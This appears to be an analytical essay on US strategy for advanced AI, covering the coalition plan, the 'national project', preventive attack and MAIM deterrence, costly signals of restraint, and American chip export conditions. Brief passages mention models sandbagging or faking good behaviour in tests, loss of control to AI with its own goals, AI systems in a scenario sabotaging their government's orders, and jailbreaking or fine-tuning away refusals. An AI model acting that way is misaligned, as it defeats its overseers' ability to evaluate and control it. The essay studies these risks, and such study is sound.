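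By June 2026 the terms of membership were more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that members share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, speed up each other's drug approvals and defend one another. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he recommends for the United States, which include oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, a ban on using those weapons at home, and a ban on governments buying citizens' data in bulk. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the standards. The condition for membership has therefore changed from support for promoting democracy in 2024 to restraint in the use of AI.

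Amodei says that each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. This is formally right, because nobody would force a parliament to pass the safeguards. But he also wants it to become "less and less attractive to be outside" the coalition. If the plan succeeds, a country that stays out will lack advanced chips, the best medicines and protection from its neighbours' AI. Early members would join fairly freely, but the last to join would have little choice, so the same terms would come closer to imposition as the coalition became more successful.

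### The national project, step by step

The fullest description of how such a plan would unfold comes from two of its opponents. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call it the "US National Project" and say they do not endorse it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default and favours an international halt. Drawing on Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others, they describe roughly these steps:

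1. *Lead.* The government helps AI companies guard their secrets and stops chips and model weights from reaching rivals. It also has to measure its lead, which is difficult because a rival can train its models to do badly on tests.
2. *Centralisation.* The government nationalises the leading companies, backs one of them or forms a partnership with them. It absorbs friendly foreign projects and blocks hostile ones. Incentives for other countries to join might include access to AI, but also the threat of sanctions.
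3. *Automated research.* The project sets AI systems to work on AI research. Each generation helps build the next, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, until the project has superintelligence.
4. *Decisive advantage.* The project turns superintelligence into a military, economic or technological lead that no rival can overcome.
5. *Control.* The United States shuts down competing AI projects and may force other countries to submit to an international regime that it leads.

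Until the last two steps, most countries would notice little beyond tighter export rules and some pressure to join. The fourth step need not involve weapons. Barnett and Scher ask whether propaganda and "super-persuasion" could produce a decisive advantage without an attack. This would be a strange way to impose values, since people abroad would come to hold them and might never learn that anyone had intended it.

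Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would come up:

1. The American lead is too small, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. War breaks out, for example because Russia or China threatens force to stop an intelligence explosion.
4. Progress stalls because chips run short or automated research brings too little improvement.
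5. The AI turns out to have goals of its own, and people lose control of it.
6. Superintelligence does not produce a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Government fails: someone uses the AI to seize power, or the steps needed to secure the world prove too invasive to be politically possible.

They rate three of the project's risks as high: losing control of AI, war, and permanently locking in bad values or conditions. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and similar actors as low, because one guarded project leaks less than many open ones. They rate their preferred halt as low-risk on everything except lock-in, which they rate as medium because any body able to stop AI worldwide could also abuse that power. These ratings are the judgements of two committed critics and aren't based on calculation. But Aschenbrenner himself worries about most of the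 same failures, including theft, sabotage and loss of control.

In describing the goal, Barnett and Scher write that the United States might use a decisive advantage to reduce AI risks from other countries, "potentially while imposing US values globally", and cite *Machines of Loving Grace* for this. The phrase is harsher than the essay, in which Amodei gives the lead to a coalition and writes about democracy, which many countries chose for themselves. It fits the fifth step better, because a government that can force others into a regime can also write its values into the rules.

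### How much intervention stability would need

Barnett and Scher also ask what "minimal amount of intervention" in other countries would keep the world stable, and give AI-enabled surveillance as an example. They leave the question open and suggest that a successful project could pass it to its superintelligent AI.

How much US control would change other countries' institutions depends largely on how much hardware it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre, foreign inspectors can count the chips and leave a country's laws mostly alone. But algorithms keep improving, and Barnett and Scher point out that this could let more and more existing hardware support dangerous work. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small firms, and perhaps eventually private homes, and many democracies would have to rewrite their privacy laws to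 allow it. Limiting one technology could therefore change domestic institutions even if the American government had no wish to spread its values.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a "slowdown" ending in which the United States pools its compute, makes its AI safe and stays ahead of China. The two countries sign a treaty that their AI systems negotiated. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and free elections follow. Other countries go through similar changes, and most of the world joins a federal government that has the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

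The scenario is not a recommendation, and AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* urges the United States to prepare to coordinate with its adversaries. Because the scenario is fiction, it is not evidence that events would go this way. It does show that a country could sign an agreement about AI and still lose its system of government, because the side with the better AI could bring about regime change without writing it into the treaty.

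### The case for an American lead

The main argument for the strategy is that somebody will lead in AI, and that a dictatorship's lead would be much worse than an American one. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot or might join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that robot forces would obey without fail, and that AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent, so a dictatorship could become permanent. China has already used AI to watch and repress the Uyghurs, and it sells surveillance technology abroad. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that Chinese regulations also require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". If the United States held back, other countries might import another country's values instead.

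A coalition could make modest demands. If it asked its members only to reject AI-powered repression, it would be enforcing rights that most governments have already endorsed, at least formally.

A long lead might also make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that a leader two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control and still be ahead, while a leader only two months ahead would probably keep going. He regards a safety treaty between equals as fanciful, because either side could win everything by secretly breaking it.

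### Replies to that case

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that people are usually choosing between policies that affect how long after the United States China gets advanced AI, perhaps three to six months or perhaps six to twelve. They rarely choose which of the two countries gets it. The evils of a permanent Chinese dictatorship over the world are a much stronger reason to avoid falling behind than to seek control over everyone else.

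In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the coalition strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. Developers, he says, are closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it, so the country that wins the race would lose control along with everyone else. He proposes that the United States and China each restrain their own companies out of self-interest, then press other countries to adopt the same standards.

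MIRI's *Summary* of its report similarly claims that even if the United States won the race and used its lead to dominate other countries, power would sooner or later pass to the AI systems. In that case nobody would impose American values on anyone. Aschenbrenner answers that the lead would give the United States time to solve the problem. That helps only if the United States can tell when its systems are safe, and MIRI notes that current models have faked good behaviour in tests. Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because it depends on the Chinese government believing in the danger as much as he does. On the narrower question of whether racing is safe, the critics seem to me to have the stronger argument.

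### Whether the project would express American values

A project run by the US government might not act on the values Americans admire. The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a government that had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. The accusation is heated, but the American record of installing reliable anti-communists during the Cold War gives it some support.

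American institutions restrain the government at home. Commenters in the LessWrong thread cite elections, courts and a free press, and one adds that the United States has far more people working on AI safety than China does. But the person who started the thread is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections. Amodei's safeguards also treat Americans and foreigners differently. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans but sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries.

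Secrecy would weaken the restraints further. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders. Americans also already disagree about the values that should govern AI, including for the uses that would matter most to people abroad. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it.

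Drexel wants the United States to lead in AI but doubts that its lead would automatically spread its values. American engineers designed the early internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a system of censorship and surveillance with help from American companies. He thinks American AI may also be eroding American values at home, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation.

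### Whether a decisive lead is within reach

Drexel also argues that neither country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. Chinese labs trail American ones by only months and spend a fraction as much. He says that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly take off by improving itself. He points to the atomic bomb, whose inventors expected a lasting advantage, though the American monopoly ended after four years.

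The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI, and China had 15%. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

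Anthropic put the American lead in models at only "several months" or more in May 2026, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in December. Anthropic says the gap is this small because Chinese labs get around the chip controls and train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. It believes that stopping both practices could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with those labs and would profit from the measures it recommends. But it reports that executives at top Chinese labs also name scarce compute as a chief constraint and worry about falling further behind.

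Whether any of these leads would be decisive depends on the pace of progress. Amodei describes a hopeless mismatch, like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen, but he assumes a three-year lead. A lead of several months would give a far smaller advantage unless AI starts to improve itself very fast. Drexel may be too quick to set that possibility aside. Amodei notes that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic expects models to do more and more of the research behind their successors, so an advantage in compute would grow into an advantage in models. Segal, however, writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, and that many lab leaders believe they will but other researchers are more sceptical.

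Faster progress would make each month of lead more valuable, but it would not make the lead easier to keep. As Aschenbrenner warns, a thief who copied the weights of an automated researcher could also start an intelligence explosion. Superhuman weapon designs would still have to be manufactured, and China has added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China's nuclear weapons could also deter an American government from using its advantage, even if AI had made them less reliable. The United States could gain a decisive lead over China, but on present evidence it does not have one and cannot count on getting one.

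Most other countries are in a much weaker position than China. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, and thinks that middle-ranking countries may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself. The United States can put heavy pressure on these countries by withholding chips and models, even without a decisive advantage. How much they must concede depends largely on whether China offers a good enough substitute. Drexel expects cheap Chinese AI to outsell slightly better American products across much of the developing world.

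## Promises of restraint and the risk of preventive attack

A government that expects the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI, and with it the power to dictate terms, might sabotage the American programme or even go to war to prevent this. The United States therefore has a motive to promise not to use its lead to destroy other states. Aschenbrenner's offer to China depends on such a promise.

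### Why a state might attack first

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before a conflict that may come later. The attacker thinks fighting now would be less bad than waiting, whether or not it thinks the rival is about to strike.

This motive would remain even if American leaders sincerely meant to leave China alone. Once they had an overwhelming advantage, nothing would force them to keep their promise, and Chinese leaders can see this in advance. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large coming shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do.

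Governments have thought this way before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They think a race to superintelligence would alarm rivals however it turned out, because the leading country would either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to decide whether its rivals survived.

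In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND writes that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against other countries' nuclear programmes.

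### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to build a strategy on this fear. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own cities. A state that tries to monopolise advanced AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to try. In their view this already describes the position of the United States and China. Rivals could escalate step by step:

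1. Spies read developers' messages and find out how far a project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a model, for example by corrupting its data. Training is unpredictable enough that developers might blame an ordinary fault.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or hits targets that have nothing to do with AI.

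Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary and that even a determined state could not protect its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Under this proposal, rival states would keep the standoff stable by remaining vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. States would agree to leave their AI projects unfortified, to build large data centres far from cities, and to state in advance how they would respond to particular acts. They would also inspect one another's facilities, so that nobody mistook a chatbot service for a bid for superintelligence.

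If this worked, the United States could not get far enough ahead to dictate terms to China. Smaller countries would gain less. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections from their rivals, but a weak country that received such a demand could hardly make a threat in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the major powers to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states".

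The scheme has serious weaknesses. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. The paper also argues that neither could tell when to strike, because AI research has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, and that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably block the attack. Mazarr adds that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal policy.

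Mazarr's point about timing is the most damaging. A government knows when a nuclear attack has hit it, but under MAIM it would have to guess how dangerous a rival's research had become, and a wrong guess could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, mainly because deterrence would slow both sides down. But deterrence would not stop AI progress for good, and if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

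Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make their own harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race. Greater resilience would make an attack less tempting, but Mueller points out that it also removes a source of reassurance. A country whose programme is open to attack can reassure a rival, because the rival could punish it for misbehaving.

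### Why war may still be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms. According to a later version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, leaders would have to hold three beliefs at once: that AI was about to put them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that using force would not set off a general war that destroyed them anyway.

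Nuclear weapons make the first of these beliefs hard to justify. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with superintelligence could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's weapons at once or by building an almost perfect defence. Either would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, without rehearsal. The enemy could meanwhile add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle bombs into the other country's cities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that an attempt to disable an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads working.

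Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has not managed to make it give up its nuclear weapons programme. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not let the United States impose a new government on China. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, so the argument gives little reason to think they could resist.

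China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering and then copy the results. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports in early 2026, Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr agrees and expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps. This assumption of gradual progress is the weakest part of the case against war, because automated AI research could greatly speed up those steps.

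The risk of a preventive attack depends more on what leaders believe about AI's military power than on what is true. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, and Fearon disagrees. A Chinese general who finds Aschenbrenner convincing has a reason to plan an attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller therefore advises the American government not to exaggerate AI's military potential, though he admits that the government will struggle to be heard over companies that attract investment by exaggerating it.

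Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If the United States reached AGI first, it would therefore be more likely to attack than its rivals. Other countries would then face the danger of an American strike on their AI programmes. Such a strike is one way the United States could carry out the last step of the national project that Barnett and Scher describe.

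### What the United States could promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They call such an attack "trampling" and define "restraint" as deciding not to trample anyone, even if AI made it easy. They recommend restraint for America's own sake, because a war with a powerful rival would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

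The promise would have to come from the US government, even though private companies build the models. Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as though the company were an extension of American state power, so assurances from a company would probably not satisfy them.

Complete trust may not be necessary. A rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. Each doubt makes waiting look safer. One of Patell and Guest's formal models gives a rule for when a rival attacks:

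p > c / V

Here p is the chance that the United States will overrun the rival, c is what the rival loses by attacking first, and V is what it loses if the United States overruns it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rival loses 100 if the United States overruns it, 30 if it attacks first, and nothing if neither happens. Attacking then has the lower expected loss whenever the rival puts the chance of being overrun above 30/100, or 0.3. If it sees a 0.6 chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 0.6 chance that the United States would then use it, the risk of being overrun is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the rival attacks. If reassurance cuts the chance that the United States would use its advantage to 0.4, the risk falls to 0.24 and the rival holds off.

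The rival in this example is still very suspicious, since it sees a 40% chance that the United States would overrun it if it could. If it were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the risk would be 0.4 and it would attack. The calculation also assumes that an attack is sure to work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the threshold for attacking would double to 0.6. Spreading data centres across the country would make an attack less likely to succeed, so it might prevent a war even where promises would fail.

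Patell and Guest identify two problems that make any such promise hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that AI would change the position of the country making the promise. A $100 billion fine would hurt the United States today, but it might be trivial if AI had made the country vastly richer. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a country would behave after that shift, because other countries can still resist it now.

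The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A sincere president leaves office, and even the same president may change their mind once victory looks easy. Under Patell and Guest's rule, the rival would attack if it saw more than a 0.3 chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive, whatever that government signaled about its present intentions. This threshold assumes the illustrative losses above and that an American advantage is certain.

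### Four ways to back a promise

Promises are easy to make, so governments often back them with a sacrifice. Patell and Guest test four kinds of costly signal in a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal with a cost of m. The rival then decides whether to attack, which would cost each side c. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive government gains G by using it, and a restrained one gains nothing.

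The table shows what an aggressive government would end up with if the rival waited.

| Signal | When the cost falls | If it uses its advantage | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | G − m | 0 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | G − m | −m |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | G − m | −m |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | G − m | 0 |

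*Tying hands* means making a promise that would be damaging to break, usually because the public and other governments would punish the leader who broke it. An aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid a war and decide later whether to keep it, so the promise does not reveal whether a government is aggressive. It works in the game if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from conquest (m ≥ G), because even an aggressive government would then keep its word.

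The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is probably too small to deter the United States. American voters might not punish a president for betraying an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. The United States would still lose the world's goodwill, but Patell and Guest think that goodwill isn't valuable enough to make it keep its promise.

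Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a preventive attack. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state, so that members would have a chance to object. The law would need careful wording to cover AI-run weapons. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI-run weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day, so similar wording could miss it. The law on covert action also has gaps, since in some circumstances a president can limit notice to eight members of Congress.

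*Sunk costs* are costs that a government incurs immediately and cannot recover. A government can use them to show resolve, for example by mobilising its army in a crisis, but not to show restraint. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will accept a higher sunk cost to look peaceful. Suppose, again for illustration, that the United States would lose 30 from a war and gain 50 from conquest. An aggressive government would accept a sunk cost of up to 80 to keep the rival from attacking, because it would avoid the loss of 30 and gain the 50. A restrained government would accept only up to 30, so any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one too.

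*Instalment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for much the same reason. The government has to pay them whether or not it attacks, so they don't affect its decision.

With *reducible costs*, the United States would hand over something valuable as a deposit and get it back only by keeping its promise. As with tying hands, the potential loss must be worth at least as much as the conquest. The advantage over tying hands is that the loss is material and does not depend on what voters or foreign governments think.

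Patell and Guest's most practical example is to put many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This avoids having to set a date for returning the deposit, after which the United States would be free to attack. A large enough deposit would still be hard to find once AI had made the United States rich. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

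Of the four, only deposits and tying hands could therefore restrain an aggressive government. Both depend on a penalty, and nobody knows how to make it large enough. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a deposit on this scale is far beyond anything the American government would now consider.

### Taking the option away

The strongest promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to trample other countries. The United States might build AI without dangerous abilities such as designing new superweapons or running devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build AI that had these abilities but refused to use them to threaten another country's existence, even if the US government ordered it to.

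One way to attempt the second is through a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Developers train their models to follow it, but the models don't always do so. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged in the United Nations Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. The proposal is unusual because the model's values would restrain the American government rather than foreign users.

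Even a clause that officials could easily delete would be some evidence of good intentions. It would be stronger if the government had to announce any change and let auditors check who was using a version without the clause. But it would become a real guarantee only if every American model obeyed it without fail, and there are four obstacles to that:

- *Obedience.* Users regularly get models to do things their developers have forbidden. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply train its refusals away, and in this case the Americans would hold the weights.
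- *Verification.* A rival would have to check that the models it knew about were safe, and also that no secret ones existed. The second check might mean letting foreigners track much of the computing power in the United States. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused similar access to its mines and factories.
- *Dual use.* AI that helps with ordinary science could produce discoveries that people then turn into weapons without its help. Blocking such research would also block a great deal of useful work.
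- *Successor models.* A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a new model that does not refuse. Developers could try to make each generation pass the guarantee on, but then they might be unable to correct a mistake. Someone could use the same method to fix much worse principles in place.

Weapons could have similar limits. Patell and Guest describe a missile that shuts itself down if it crosses into an adversary's airspace. This is easier to build than a weapon that can determine who started a war, because the missile only has to track its own location. But these limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the American arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody could remove them.

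Patell and Guest do not think any single measure would be enough, but they hope several together could reassure a rival already unsure whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage. That seems plausible, and the worked example shows why. The same measures would probably fail if the advantage looked certain, so the United States would do best to make its promises early.

### What a kept promise would still allow

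Restraint in Patell and Guest's sense protects little beyond a country's survival. The United States could keep its promise and still use superior AI to demand that a country close its data centres, admit inspectors, open its markets or rewrite its laws on speech. Even bombing a data centre would not break the promise, since a country can survive that.

A promise to spare a country might not protect its government. The US occupation replaced Japan's political system, though the country survived. Chinese leaders would care a great deal about this difference, particularly because Amodei wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. A promise to respect sovereignty would offer broader protection, because the UN Charter forbids more than destroying a state, but it would still allow economic pressure. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a model trained to follow international law might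 refuse to help plan a coup but still help plan a chip embargo.

Patell and Guest prefer to keep the promise narrow because they worry that adversaries could use the same methods to extract unreasonable commitments from the United States. The concern is sensible for an American government trying to avoid a war, but a narrow promise would not rule out most forms of imposition.

The argument for restraint also depends on the other country being able to do serious harm. Fear of preventive attack gives Washington a reason to reassure China, which can threaten a war that the United States badly wants to avoid, but no reason to reassure Chile or Kenya, which can't. Those countries would benefit from a guarantee that stopped American AI from being used to overrun any country. A promise backed by a deposit or a reputation would protect only the countries it named, and only from destruction.

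## Chips and AI packages supplied on American conditions

Most countries that want frontier AI have to buy it, and the United States government can stop nearly all of them from buying the best chips. Since January 2025, two administrations have attached conditions to the supply. President Biden's officials designed a worldwide licensing system with national caps. President Trump's officials abandoned it, negotiated separate deals with friendly governments, and began promoting complete packages of American AI. Nearly all the conditions in both approaches concern security and China. Biden's officials also included human rights terms, but nobody enforced their system.

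### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Brazil may never enter the United States. American officials can still require a licence for the sale under the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The version for AI chips appears in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule applies when three things are true:

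1. The product is of a listed kind, such as an advanced AI chip or a computer that contains one.
2. The maker used listed American technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant that itself came from such technology. One major piece of equipment is enough.
3. The product is going to a place the rule covers. For advanced AI chips, that means anywhere in the world.

American law treats a chip made abroad with American technology much as if it had come from the United States, and the buyer's country and plans determine whether the sale needs a licence. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines and design software, so the rule covers almost every leading AI chip. In 2020 the United States used an earlier version to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. If TSMC had refused to comply, it would have risked losing its own access to American tools. American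 control therefore depends less on Taiwanese goodwill than the location of the factories would suggest.

In 2025 BIS extended the same reasoning to AI models. A company outside the United States that trained a closed model with at least 10²⁶ calculations on chips under American jurisdiction would have needed an American licence to send the weights abroad, even if no American had worked on the model. Developers remained free to publish weights openly. BIS repealed the control on weights in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the rule for chips.

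### Why depending on one supplier gives that supplier leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks often grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off (the *chokepoint effect*). Many people had hoped that trade would instead make countries depend on each other and so behave more cautiously.

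Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman add that a government needs both control of a hub and the laws and agencies to use it.

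AI chips fit the theory well. Nvidia and TSMC are the hubs, the foreign direct product rule is the law, and BIS is the agency. American officials learn from licence applications who is buying chips and where the chips will go, and they can stop a purchase by refusing the licence.

Countries that buy American-designed chips also depend on the United States far more than it depends on them. If Poland stopped buying these chips, Nvidia would lose a small part of its sales, whereas Polish companies would lose access to most of the world's best AI hardware if the United States stopped supplying them. This imbalance grows as a country builds more of its economy on the chips, so a generous offer today can give the supplier more leverage later. But each time the supplier uses that leverage, it gives other countries a reason to look for alternatives, which China is trying to provide.

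### The Diffusion Framework

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before Biden left office, justifying it mainly by the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

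The framework divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without a limit.
- China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect BIS to refuse them.
- Nearly everyone else faced a national cap. This middle group included India, Israel, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies.

The top group left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members. One was Poland, which belongs to NATO and could previously buy these chips without a licence. A middle-tier country such as Poland would have had four main ways to get them:

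| Route | Most chips available | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer each year | A signed promise to avoid forbidden uses |
| Basic national cap | About 50,000 from 2025 to 2027 | A licence for each sale |
| Higher national cap | About 100,000 | An agreement between the two governments |
| Trusted national company | About 320,000 per company by 2027 | An agreement between governments, plus conditions on the company |

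The chip counts are the White House's conversions. BIS set the caps in units of processing performance, with a basic allowance of 790 million per country. Dividing that by 50,000 chips gives about 15,800 units per chip, roughly the score of Nvidia's H100. A country that bought faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them.

Small orders and sales to trusted companies did not count towards the national cap. Cloud companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for worldwide trusted status, which let them put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Poland might therefore have hosted a great deal of computing power, most of it owned by foreign companies.

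### What Poland would have had to change

The Polish government could have done nothing and accepted the basic cap. To double the cap, it would have had to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States, which would probably have meant new laws or regulations. Clean energy has little obvious connection with keeping chips away from China, so this condition reached further into domestic policy than security required.

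A Polish company that wanted trusted status would have faced much more detailed terms. The most important were these:

- *Security.* Server rooms could have no windows, and guards or an intrusion alarm had to cover the site at all hours. The company had to report its chips and customers to BIS every six months, keep records for five years and allow inspections.
- *Separation from China.* The company had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. It had to follow American rules on investing in China, even though it was not American. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.
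- *Limits on frontier models.* The company needed American permission to train a frontier model in Poland. It also could not keep the weights of the most advanced closed models in a Polish data centre that it owned and ran itself, because only companies from the United States or the 18 partners could hold them there. It could still use those models over the internet through a company that was allowed to hold them.
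- *Human rights.* The company needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. It had to keep its chips from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive genetic collection or other repression of democracy.

The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. BIS was probably thinking mainly of thieves and smugglers, but the wording could also cover the host government. That would undercut Patell and Guest's idea of placing American chips abroad as a deposit, which works only if the host can seize them.

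The human rights terms would have changed little for an ordinary Polish company, since Polish and European law already forbid most of what they ruled out. They would have mattered more in a country whose police use AI to find dissidents. Even there, they would have applied only to the company and its chips, so the government could have kept its censorship law and enforced it with other computers. The terms protected freedoms that most governments have formally endorsed, so they would have exported widely shared values more than distinctively American ones. But BIS would have decided what counted as repression, and a buyer that disagreed could have lost its trusted status.

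For most middle-tier countries this was probably not imposition. Fifty thousand advanced chips would have covered a good deal of ordinary use in hospitals, universities and offices, and small orders were allowed in addition. A government that wanted its own frontier industry had much less choice. The best Chinese chips were scarce and less efficient, and the framework had removed the option of buying American-designed ones without a licence. Gruber calls the ability to remove other countries' options in this way "go it alone" power.

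Poland could not have changed the terms by itself. BIS set the caps, could revise them every year, and usually issued licences for one year at a time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides its members into classes, but the weaker class can cite the treaty and has a formal role in amending it. A middle-tier government had only its agreement with Washington. It could end that agreement, but its companies might then have lost their trusted status.

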